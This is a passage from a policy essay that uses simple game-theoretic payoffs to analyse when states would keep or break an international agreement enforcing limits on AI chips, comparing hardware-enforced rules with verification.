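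A state may also break an agreement it would like to keep if it expects its rival to break it first. With a 20% chance of catastrophe and the other numbers unchanged, keeping the agreement is worth 1 if the rival keeps it too, but only 0.3 if the rival breaks it. Breaking it is worth 0.9 if the rival would have kept it, and 0.6 if both break it together with equal chances of winning. The state should therefore keep the agreement only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 25%. This means inspections can prevent a breach by reassuring honest members, even if inspectors never catch anyone cheating.

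The model has only two possible endings, victory and catastrophe, but Aarne and Petrie explain that a range of good and bad outcomes can be reduced to an equivalent average. The assumption that the risk stays the same however large the winner's lead is more doubtful. With winning worth 1.5, a 40% risk would deter even a state certain to win, because its payoff would be 0.9. But a state far ahead could slow down and take more care without losing its lead. If this cut the risk to 10%, its payoff would be 1.35.

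Real breaches also vary in severity. A member might refuse one inspection or quietly study how to break its own chips, and its partners would be reluctant to end the whole agreement over either. If the partners found a secret data centre, they would have to wonder how many others there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could offer extra inspections for a time to rebuild trust.

Having nine players changes the numbers most. The first to break the agreement would face eight rivals, so it might win only a third of the time, but it could also gain more by winning. If a state valued power in proportion to its share, going from one-ninth to the whole would be worth 9 times what it has now. Its payoff from breaking the agreement would be 3 × (1 − p), compared with 1 for staying in, so only a risk above 67% would deter it. If the other eight pooled their chips and cut its chance of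 winning to 10%, its payoff would be at most 0.9, and it would do better to stay in whatever the risk. The 11% figure therefore can't be applied to the nine governments. The stability of their agreement would depend heavily on whether the rest could respond together.

### A state that escapes alone

Aarne and Petrie worry about a weakness particular to rules enforced by chips. Suppose the ninth state finds a software flaw that lets it remove the restrictions from thousands of its chips at once, while the other eight states' chips remain restricted. If every government must sign a change to the rules, the ninth can refuse to sign a fix for the flaw, or any relaxation that would let the others compete, and so remain the only state not bound by the agreement.

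Aarne and Petrie think that many important states could find such agreements unacceptable if there were even a possibility that one member could free its own chips and still hold a veto over the others. If decisions needed only six of nine members, a lone cheat would lose that veto. The other eight could then approve a repair, but it might not help, because the cheat could refuse to install it on the chips it had already freed. The eight would need a way to release their own chips quickly, and a thief who obtained it could end the agreement for everyone.

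### Enforced rules or verification

If chips only verify compliance, they report a breach but don't block it. A government can leave more easily than under joint authorization, but the others can also retaliate more easily, including by dropping the restrictions themselves. This keeps the advantage of leaving first small.

Suppose that in the model winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If quick detection limits the first state's chance of winning to 55%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.66. If the state has secretly escaped enforced rules and its rivals need months to free their own chips, its chance might be 90%, which would make breaking the agreement worth 1.08. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, provided that states can't defeat the checks. But a state under enforced rules has to find a flaw before it can leave suddenly, so the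 comparison also depends on how likely it is to find one.

A serious drawback of verification is that the race can begin at full speed if deterrence fails, because every state still has large numbers of unrestricted chips. In the model, a more dangerous race makes the agreement more stable. Raising the race's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 40% cuts the payoff for a breach from 0.66 to 0.50, but it also doubles the chance of catastrophe if a government miscalculates and breaches the agreement anyway.

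Retaliation also requires the others to find the breach. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to open military data centres or classified research programmes even if it has nothing to hide. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm this, but they would lose all the chips' benefits.

Petrie and colleagues see a role for enforcement where threats don't work, as with terrorists who don't fear punishment or states powerful enough to resist it. Enforcement is also better if a breach could succeed before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie don't currently find it plausible that a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, but the ninth state could find a dangerous flaw in its neighbour's power grid in an afternoon and would still know about it after any retaliation. The nine governments therefore have good reason to enforce the lock on their shared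 model, even if they rely on verification for the chips each of them owns.
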